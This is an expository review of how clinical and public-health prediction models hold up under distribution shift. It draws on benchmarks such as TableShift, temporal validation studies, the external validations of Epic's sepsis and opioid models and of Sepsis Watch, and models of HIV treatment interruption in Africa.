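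A model can express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers, but under distribution shift those sets may have to be larger than necessary. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study models whose sets, such as "malaria or dengue", must include the right answer for, say, 90% of the people with each disease. Suppose that all dengue patients in one district have typical symptoms, while some in another have unusual ones. The mix of symptoms among all patients is the same in both districts, and only the diagnoses differ. A rule that has to work in both must include dengue in the set for many patients with unusual symptoms, even though none of these patients has dengue in the first district. More unlabelled patients don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the mix of symptoms,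 which is the same in both districts.

The result applies when there are no limits on how the new setting can differ from the old one. Han and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or some other stated link between the two. Such an assumption works by excluding one of the two districts in advance. If the ministry excludes the wrong one, the inputs may not reveal the mistake.

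The alternative is to collect outcomes, and Han and colleagues calculate how many are needed. Halving the permitted error in a threshold takes about four times as many outcomes. Below a minimum number, their method can only answer that every class is possible, which is useless. For two classes, with 90% coverage of each and 95% confidence, the minimum is 42 people with the disease and 42 without. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 42 people with the disease means testing about 2,100 people chosen at random.

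## Benchmark experiments: training on one period or place and testing on another

Researchers can study distribution shift using old data with known outcomes. In a benchmark experiment, they split the records by year, region, hospital or type of patient, train a model on one side of the split and test it on the other.

Researchers also hold back some records from the training side of the split. The model's score on those records is the in-distribution, or home, score. Its score on the other side is the out-of-distribution, or away, score, and the difference between the two is the shift gap. Because the researchers control the split, they can give every competing method the same data.

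### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In some of the best-known early experiments, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from American hospitals (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). About 34% of the images from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify almost perfectly which of the two an image came from, helped by details such as the metal markers technicians use to show left and right.

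Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A network can therefore score well in internal validation by using the hospital as a shortcut. The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out images from the same hospitals, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar flaw in COVID-19 detectors. The training images of patients with COVID-19 came from different sources than those of patients without it, and the detectors relied partly on text markers and the edges of the image. They were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals.

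### TableShift

Most public health data are tables, not images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from American data and compares 19 methods on them.

Several of the tasks use surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The diabetes and hypertension tasks use a telephone survey of more than 400,000 adults a year. The childhood lead task uses a smaller survey that includes blood tests. The model predicts from questionnaire answers alone whether a child's blood lead is above the national reference value. Such predictions could help where laboratory tests are too expensive.

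The table gives results on seven health-related tasks for CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone, calculated from the share of people with the outcome.

| Task | Training group | Test group | CatBoost, home → away | Always "no", home → away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised blood lead | Children in better-off families | Children in or near poverty | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
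| Sepsis within 6 hours | First 47 hours in intensive care | Later hours | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
| Diabetes | White non-Hispanic adults | All other adults | 87.7% → 83.3% | 87.3% → 82.6% |
| Death in hospital | Intensive care patients without Medicare or Medicaid | Those with either | 93.4% → 89.2% | 91.5% → 87.6% |
| Readmission with diabetes | Patients not admitted through the emergency room | Emergency room patients | 65.9% → 61.8% | 58.4% → 50.6% |
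| Hypertension | Adults of normal weight or below | Overweight and obese adults | 67.0% → 59.9% | 59.8% → 41.6% |
| Public health insurance | Low-income people without a disability | Those with a disability | 81.4% → 69.0% | 77.6% → 36.4% |

None of the 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues tried, including CatBoost, was more accurate on the lead task than answering "no" for every child. The models almost certainly predicted that no child, or almost none, had raised lead. Their accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points because raised lead was more common among the poorer children (8.0%, compared with 2.9%). The sepsis and diabetes results have much the same explanation.

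If π is the share of people with the outcome, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

A model that almost never answers "yes" has a sensitivity near 0 and a specificity near 1. Its accuracy is therefore close to 1 − π, where π is the share of people with the outcome, and falls by about as much as π rises. This probably explains part of one of TableShift's main findings, that the shift gap is larger where π changes more (a correlation of 0.71). For the same reason, the drop in accuracy on the lead task doesn't show whether the models got worse at ranking children by risk. The hypertension and insurance tasks are more informative, because CatBoost clearly beats the constant answer in both groups.

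Gardner and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.81 between home and away accuracy across all tasks and methods. They conclude that improving a model on familiar data is likely to improve it elsewhere. But some tasks are easier than others both at home and away, which would produce a correlation even if home accuracy didn't help in choosing a model for any one task. On the hypertension task, ten of the twelve methods had home accuracies between 66.4% and 67.8%, while their away accuracies ranged from 58.3% to 63.4%.

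TableShift can't show how often models fail in new settings, because its developers chose splits that produced a performance gap. When several splits were plausible, they tried each and kept the one with the largest gap. Splitting the sepsis data by hospital, arguably the most natural test, produced no gap, so they split it by time in intensive care instead.

### Methods designed for robustness

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training records. Gardner and colleagues compared it with several methods meant to cope better with shift. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the error on the worst mix of records still close to the training data. One version, Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group in the training data has the highest error.

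Domain generalisation methods need training data from at least two groups, such as regions, and try to learn patterns that hold in all of them. For example, CORAL trains a neural network so that its internal summaries of the data have similar averages and correlations in each group. Invariant risk minimisation tries to learn a summary of the data for which the same final prediction rule works best in every group.

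None of these methods consistently beat ordinary tree-based models. CatBoost, a tree-based model, averaged 99.4% of the best away accuracy achieved by any method across the 15 tasks. Gardner and colleagues report weak evidence that some robust methods reduce the shift gap, but mostly by lowering home accuracy.

Even this weak evidence is doubtful. The benchmark includes a task from tutoring software, on which accuracy fell by about 35 points at new schools. The averages for ordinary models include this task. The averages for domain generalisation methods leave it out, because its roughly 700 training schools made those methods impractical to run. Averaging the published scores over the nine tasks that all of the methods below completed gives a fairer comparison:

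| Method | Home accuracy | Away accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |

The other four domain generalisation methods had gaps of 4.6 to 6.6 points. On these nine tasks, domain generalisation lowered the away accuracy and widened the gap.

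Methods for label shift did not solve the problem either. On the insurance task, the accuracy of one such method fell from 77.6% to 36.4%, the same as answering "no" for everyone.

### Testing on later years

TableShift mostly splits people by group, but a health service also needs to know how long a model will stay accurate. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) train a model on the records a developer would have had by a given date, then test it on each later period. A cancer model trained on data up to 1990, for example, gets a separate score for every year from 1991 to 2013. They repeat this for every possible cutoff date, using American data on cancer, COVID-19, liver transplants, intensive care and chest X-rays.

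The usual practice is to pool data from all years and hold back random patients for testing. This gave a higher AUROC than a developer could have got from almost any model available at the time, because the training data included records that did not yet exist. Zhou and colleagues checked the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health, and none had tested a model over time.

The largest sudden drops in performance were in the cancer registries, probably because of changes in how they recorded data. In 1988, the registries introduced a new set of codes for how far a tumour had spread, and models that predicted five-year survival improved. In 2003, the registries dropped those codes, and many of the models got much worse.

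The drop depended on which years the models were trained on. Some models were trained on only the four most recent years, so by the 1990s all their training records contained the new codes. Models trained on the whole history since 1975 had also learned to predict without those codes, and they avoided the drop on lung cancer. They still avoided it when Zhou and colleagues cut the longer history down to the same number of records as the four-year window, so the advantage didn't come from having more data.

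Older data were not always useful. In the CDC's national COVID-19 data, models trained on the latest four months did better than models trained on the full history, regardless of the gap between training and testing. That dataset had 941,140 hospital patients and few inputs, so four months still provided plenty of data, and the pandemic was changing quickly. In a much smaller COVID-19 dataset from Pennsylvania, using the full history was better. A small health programme probably needs to keep its old records in the training data, even if conditions have changed.

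Zhou and colleagues also found that the model that performed best at first did not always stay the best. On the national COVID-19 data, neural networks and tree-based models beat logistic regression for about seven months and then mostly did worse. Logistic regression overtook the neural network after about five years for colon cancer and about four years for lung cancer. A ministry may therefore be better off with a simple model if it can't update it often.

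Not every dataset showed a decline. Models that predicted death in intensive care, for example, were fairly stable from year to year. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the same database, from a hospital in Boston, and found that the effect of time depended on the outcome. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 to make four predictions about each patient four hours after arrival in intensive care. The effect was largest for sepsis, where AUROC dropped by as much as 0.090 in 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues estimate that among 100 patients, of whom 11 would typically develop sepsis, the outdated model would miss one more case than its developers would have expected.

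Guo and colleagues then tested whether domain generalisation could prevent the decline, treating each three-year period as a group. They also tried domain adaptation, which uses records from the new period without their outcomes. They gave the adaptation methods up to 1,500 such records from 2017–2019.

Neither approach made models consistently more robust than ordinary training on the same years, 2008–2016. When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods, the best settings tended to make what they added to ordinary training so weak that it had little effect, and strengthening it did not help. More recent outcome data helped more. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised AUROC by up to 0.049, and training on 2017–2019 raised it by up to another 0.071.

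*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites a study by Hai and colleagues as evidence that domain generalisation works for predicting readmission in diabetic patients across hospitals and populations. But on a similar readmission task in TableShift, all six domain generalisation methods did worse than an ordinary neural network. The results may depend on how the data were split and how well the researchers tuned the ordinary model.

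### Pretrained models

Another approach is to start from a model already trained on a large amount of other data. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* tests this with networks that first learn general patterns from unlabelled patient records and then adapt to a specific prediction. The paper reports that this made models more robust to change over time.

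TabPFN v2 is a pretrained model for tables of any kind. It learned from large numbers of artificial datasets, and it makes predictions for a new table by reading the labelled rows together with the rows that need a prediction, without further training. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared it with six other models on nine shifted datasets, including TableShift's diabetes and readmission tasks. They ranked the models on four measures of performance, and the average ranks (1 is best) were:

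| Model | Average rank under shift |
|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 4.25 |
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 5.00 |
| Basic neural network | 6.00 |

XGBoost, a tree-based model, was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. This is plausible because TabPFN v2's broad pretraining can help with unfamiliar inputs but can't reveal a change in P(Y|X).

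The comparison is somewhat unfair to TabPFN v2, whose stated limit is about 10,000 rows. Eight of the nine training sets exceeded that limit, some with around 40,000 rows. Cheng and colleagues still recommend TabPFN v2 for small datasets, which are common in public health, but these nine datasets provide little evidence about how it performs on them.

Their results on diabetes data without shift also show why accuracy can mislead. TabPFN v2 had an accuracy of 87.5%, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 51.0%, barely above the 50% that comes from giving everyone the same answer. The model ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.816, but labelled very few of them diabetic. A screening programme could still use that ranking by choosing a lower threshold for a positive result.

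Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens when inputs disappear, as they might when a clinic stops ordering a test. On yes-or-no tasks, losing 60% of the inputs reduced TabPFN v2's average accuracy from 85.2% to 63.5%, and CatBoost's from 86.9% to 71.4%.

### Changing one thing at a time

A split by hospital or year can change the patients, the definition of the outcome and the recording system at once. Reps (2025) describes an experiment that varies these separately, using nine prediction tasks, seven databases of health records, three ways of choosing the population and three or four definitions of each outcome. Changing the database, population or outcome definition while keeping the other two fixed can show how much discrimination, calibration and individual predicted risks change.

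The definition of the outcome matters even if the patients stay the same. Suppose 8% of patients meet a broad definition of heart failure, which requires only a diagnostic code, and 3% meet a strict one, which also requires a hospital stay. A model that is perfectly calibrated for the broad definition will overestimate the rate of the strict outcome by a factor of about 2.7. Someone who compared the predicted and observed rates without checking the definitions could easily attribute the gap to a difference in population.

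The choice of population can cause a similar problem. Researchers built COVID-19 models from health records to help decide who should get a vaccine first. If such a model is trained only on people who sought care, its risk estimates may be wrong for a vaccination programme that has to consider everyone.

Leest and colleagues propose estimating a model's performance in two steps, to account separately for changes in data processing and in the population. They first reproduce data faults in old records. If a fault has removed age from 60% of new records, for example, they remove it from a random 60% of old ones. They then use importance weighting to make the old records resemble the new population, based only on inputs that the fault didn't affect.

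One experiment added simulated faults to 12 TableShift datasets, which already contained real differences between groups. When the fault was missing values, estimates of the F1 score that assumed no change were off by 4.8 points on average. Correcting only for the population difference reduced the average error to 3.8 points, correcting only for the missing values reduced it to 4.0, and correcting for both reduced it to 2.6.

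Conditions in the main tests were favourable because the method had full information about which fault had occurred. The errors were larger when Leest and colleagues added four faults and left some of them unidentified. In a separate example with subscription data, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in a week when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

In the same example, the most visible fault was a link between tables that failed for a large share of records in one week. Repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment types would have helped more. A health ministry with few data staff could use this kind of test to decide what to repair first.

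### Shifts that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark needs records and outcomes from both the training and test settings. A clinic that closes during a war can't supply data from after the shift, and neither can a treatment programme that loses funding for follow-up visits. The available data therefore overrepresent shifts in which the health service kept running and kept its records.

Privacy rules remove more information. The Boston intensive care database gives each patient's date only to within three years, so a sudden change can look gradual, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. TableShift's lead-exposure task excludes children aged 1 to 5 because access to their data is restricted, even though young children absorb lead more easily than adults do.

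All the data in TableShift and in the experiments by Zhou and Guo come from the United States. The data include good examples of changing codes and differences between social groups, but no district where the only laboratory has closed or where half the population arrived last month. Robust methods might do better or worse under such large shifts than they did in Boston.

Most of these experiments also focus on accuracy or AUROC, although calibration often deteriorates first. Because the outcomes had already happened, the models' predictions could not affect anyone's treatment. Researchers designing a benchmark retrospectively can also choose the split, outcome and measure after seeing the results. This is harder in epidemic forecasting, where teams can submit predictions before anyone knows the outcomes.

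## External validation in hospitals and clinics

External validation can test a product that hospitals already rely on, whereas benchmark experiments mostly test models that researchers built for the purpose. The most closely studied example is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Prompt antibiotics save lives in sepsis, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable. The model's maker, Epic Systems, supplies prediction models with its patient record software. Epic had 42% of the American acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

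### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model, a form of logistic regression, from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

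The hospital had chosen a score of 6 or more as the alert threshold. Fierce Healthcare reports that sensitivity at that threshold was 33% and specificity 83%. Patients developed sepsis in 843 of the 6,971 stays with alerts, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. If they had responded every time a score passed the threshold and looked only for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to check 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

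Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model correctly flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway, so the alert might have helped only the other 183. The model failed to flag another 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about 40% of them, or roughly 680, did not get timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 870 patients whose treatment was late, or 21%. Press reports often said that it flagged 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians missed, but that figure is too low because it is a share of all 2,552 patients with sepsis.

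Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

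The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. The threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Finding the 183 patients would be a real benefit, but it would have taken about 38 alerts per patient. The point about tuning is stronger, and the 2021 study could not test it.

### How much of the gap came from timing

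Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the CDC, and counted only the scores from before a patient met those criteria.

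Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
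| Scores before any order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row is above the range Epic reported, and the second is almost identical to the 2021 result. Timing alone can therefore change the AUROC by more than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results. This makes the gap only weak evidence of distribution shift, though it doesn't prove that timing caused all of the gap, because Kamran and colleagues did not use Epic's billing-code definition and the first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun.

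The model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise, and if the patient later met the criteria, this counted as a correct prediction. Researchers call this label leakage. The doctor's judgement serves as a shortcut here, as hospital markers do in chest X-rays. In 85% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, an order that suggested treatment came before the patient met the criteria. In the table's last row, 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as choosing patients at random, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

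Some of that last drop occurred simply because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with timing in two county emergency departments in Texas, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

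### The pooled record of Epic's tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines 22 studies of Epic's models, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROCs were:

| Epic model | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration (unplanned intensive care or death on the ward) | 0.79 |
| End-of-life care | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
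| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

All five averages were lower than Epic's own figures, and those for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care fell below the confidence intervals Epic had reported. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and that some current models allow local customisation.

That objection describes the evidence fairly, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, when the review's search ended. A better reason for caution is that the studies differed widely in their patients and methods. Given the Michigan results, an average across studies that timed sepsis differently is hard to interpret.

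### The newer, locally tuned model

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at every site. To compare sites, the study set each one's threshold so that the model detected 60% of cases.

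| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to detect 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out (no early blood count) | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site. It also kept most of its performance when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The first version had failed under that restriction at Michigan.

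The results for the old version also help with the 2021 dispute. Its coefficients, the definition and the timing rule were the same at every site, yet its AUROC differed by 0.19 between the best and worst sites. Definitions can't explain that difference, so it must come from something about the patients or their care.

It is unknown whether tuning improved the new version, because all four sites tuned it and Epic had changed the type of model at the same time. Each hospital tested a model built partly from its own records, so the study is closer to four temporal validations than to a strict external validation. It provides little evidence about how the model would perform at a hospital without good records for tuning.

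Even after tuning, the scores were not comparable across sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases.

The sensitivity figures depend on the exclusion in the last row of the table. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of cases at Michigan, so a model that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects about 42% of all cases. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

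Because these alerts were live, they could have affected the outcome the study measured. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They trained the second version on local patients from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters in 2024. Its AUROC was 0.89 for the same definition of sepsis.

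Restricting the test to scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order didn't lower that figure, but restricting it to scores from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. In the earlier Michigan data, a lactate test was the first sign of clinical suspicion in nearly half of sepsis cases, so the new model may still depend partly on what doctors already suspect.

### Why sicker hospitals get worse results

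Michigan and Oregon, the two sites with the lowest AUROCs, were specialist centres with more sepsis and longer stays. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, the first version of the model also did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

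AUROC is probably lower because the patients without sepsis are different. In a cancer ward, many of them have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests for other reasons, which makes them harder to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A high rate of sepsis doesn't lower AUROC by itself, since pure label shift leaves the ranking intact.

The results from Mass General Brigham support this. The model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It was trained on patients from the same health system, so a move to unfamiliar hospitals can't be the cause of these differences. An emergency department sees people with sprained ankles as well as people close to death, and patients whose risks vary this widely are easier to rank, as with QCOVID2. The overall AUROC would be lower at a hospital with a larger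 intensive care unit, even if the model worked just as well in each department.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, did much better in a new setting than the first version of Epic's sepsis model had at Michigan. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system. Across four sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

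The most obvious difference is that all four sites were emergency departments, where Epic's models also do better. Dutta and colleagues cite a test in a safety-net hospital's emergency department in which the first version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.77 and the second 0.90. The setting therefore explains much of the contrast with Michigan's 0.63, though the definition of sepsis also differed. It doesn't explain all of it, since 0.77 is still far below the worst result at Summa.

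The rest could come from a better model, but the testers were also less independent. Five of them had worked on *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), Duke's own earlier evaluation of a sepsis model. Developers know how to map a new hospital's data to the model's inputs, which can legitimately improve the result. A hospital that installs the model without their help might do worse.

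Sepsis Watch still produced many false alarms. Valan and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252. This measure is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Epic's second version scored 0.24 at Mass General Brigham, but the two results are not strictly comparable because the measure depends on how common sepsis is. The Summa test also does not cover wards or intensive care, a gap the Duke team had already acknowledged in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

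### Opioid risk in primary care

Most overdose prevention happens outside hospitals. Epic sells a score that primary care clinics could use to decide whom to offer help, based on each patient's predicted risk of developing opioid use disorder or overdosing. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026) tested the score on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. None had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of them (0.3%) were diagnosed with it or had an overdose.

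The score ranked patients well, with a c-statistic of 0.815, but it labelled only 0.4% of them high risk. That group included 185 of the 2,362 people who later had the outcome, a sensitivity of 7.8%. The other 2,480 people in the group did not have it, so about 7% of the high-risk labels were correct.

As in TableShift's lead task, accuracy would hide this failure. The score classified 99.3% of patients correctly, but labeling every patient low risk would have been correct for 99.7%.

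People labelled high-risk had the outcome about 22 times as often as people who were not, so the label was informative. The main fault was a threshold far too high for a programme meant to reach most of the people at risk. A clinic that could contact more patients would have to use its own records to find a lower threshold.

The study also reports poor calibration, which it describes as underestimating risk for patients who experienced the outcomes. That description is not enough to judge the model's calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives most people who later overdose a risk well below 100%.

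The study also counts people with undiagnosed opioid use disorder as not having it, so it would record a false alarm whenever the score correctly flagged one of them. Where few people can get a diagnosis, this could make a good model look inaccurate, or favor a model for predicting who sees a doctor.

### What one validation can establish

Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores for the same patients at the same hospitals with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 for the research definition used in training and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, even different interpretations of when sepsis begins, all based on the same research definition, changed AUROC by up to 6%, while the choice of model changed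 it by 1–5%.

The result of an external validation therefore depends on how the outcome is defined as well as on the setting. If the definitions match, one poor result is enough to refute a claim that the model works everywhere. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own test, partly because a good result at one hospital can't establish that claim. A poor result also doesn't identify the cause, which could be distribution shift, overfitting or label leakage, a possibility raised by the sepsis studies.

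A good result also doesn't show that the warnings come early enough. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the research definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before that point, at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. If the eight cases are typical, many correct alerts would come after a good clinician had begun treatment.

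An external validation can't show whether the alerts save lives, because it compares predictions with outcomes and has no comparison group of similar patients treated without the alert. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study of Epic's model in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began. They doubt the size of the effect, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and staff who were more aware of sepsis may have recorded milder cases as sepsis.

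## External validation in HIV, tuberculosis and maternal health programmes

The review of Epic's models drew on 22 external validation studies. A similar review of models that predict interrupted HIV treatment found only two, although the programmes that might use these models treat millions of people. Most of the evidence on these models therefore comes from internal validation, including some published results that could be mistaken for external validation.

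### What HIV treatment models predict

People with HIV need antiretroviral drugs for life. If they stop, the virus rebounds, which can make them ill and more likely to infect others. Clinics usually try to trace patients after they stop coming, with mixed results. A model could help staff decide which patients to support before they stop coming.

Most of these models predict whether a patient will be more than 28 days late for the next appointment or drug refill, which HIV programmes call an interruption in treatment. Ijaiya, Troncoso and colleagues (2025), in *Use of machine learning in predicting continuity of HIV treatment*, built a typical model from the records of 41,394 people at 101 health facilities in four Nigerian states. They used patients' personal details, clinic visits, drug pickups and laboratory results, along with calculated measures such as how often a patient had been late.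 Visit history and location were the strongest predictors, while age, sex and the amount of virus in the blood contributed little.

The model's AUROC was 0.843 on held-out patients from the same facilities. It could do much worse elsewhere, because it relies on location and the interruption rate ranged from 17.1% in Adamawa State to 42.4% in Niger State. Suppose a model built only in Adamawa gives a patient in Niger State a 20% risk. If the two states differed only in their overall rates, the prior-odds correction would raise that risk to 47%. A model trained on all four states can learn each state's rate, but it has no rate for a fifth state. Training on three states and testing on the fourth would have shown how much this affects performance in a new state.

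*Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions* (Salami, Koech and colleagues, 2026) used data on 621,115 patients from every county in Kenya. On a random split, its best model had a concordance (a measure of ranking similar to AUROC) of 0.81 for first interruptions and 0.89 for repeated ones. But the study left out patients who interrupted treatment and never came back, the people a clinic would most want to find.

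The strongest predictor of repeated interruptions was the average length of a patient's interruptions before returning to care. If that average included interruptions that had not ended when the prediction was made, it partly revealed the outcome it was used to predict, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's sepsis model.

### Twelve models and two outside tests

In *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, Kwarah, da-Costa Vroom and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published up to September 2024 and found nine with 12 models of HIV treatment interruption. Six used African data and three used American data. The average AUROC was 0.668, so the models ranked patients only moderately well even in the developers' own tests.

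The abstract lists two models with external validation, but the main text lists three. Two studies probably included an external validation, and one of them tested two models. Either way, at least nine of the 12 models had no clear test outside the data used to build them.

Kwarah and colleagues rated about 75% of the models at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in a study's design or analysis could have distorted its results. The main reasons they give are poor handling of missing data, no check of calibration, and no analysis of whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm. None of the 12 models had a proper calibration result. Their table lists a "calibration" result for three models, but it is the F1 score, which doesn't measure calibration.

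For nine of the 12 models, the review could not establish how much data was missing. For five models, developers filled each gap with a single estimated value, and for two they dropped the missing values. The review found no information on how developers handled missing data for three models.

Missing data matter more for predicting treatment interruption than for predicting most outcomes. Staff have only one chance to complete the record of a patient who comes once and never returns, so a gap in the record can be a sign of interruption. A model can learn to use that sign, and its predictions will then change if a clinic hires a more careful data clerk.

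### The South African models

The best-studied models come from South Africa. In *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care*, Maskew, Parrott and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a model. They had built the first, PREDICT, from the routine records of more than 460,000 patients in two provinces, and it had an AUROC of 0.688. The second used data from clinical trials at three clinics in a different province and had an AUROC of 0.614.

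Maskew and colleagues trained the algorithm afresh on the trial data, so the lower performance there is not an external validation result. Both figures are internal results for different models, and comparing them can't show how well PREDICT would have worked at the trial clinics. Maskew and colleagues mention a separate validation of PREDICT in another part of South Africa, with almost identical performance.

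The trial result is also uncertain. The test set had 1,440 visits, about 200 of which were followed by an interruption, so a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.66 for the score. The training set included 872 patients and the test set 668, but the trials had only 1,193 patients in total, so at least 347 people must have been in both sets. This overlap could make the score too high.

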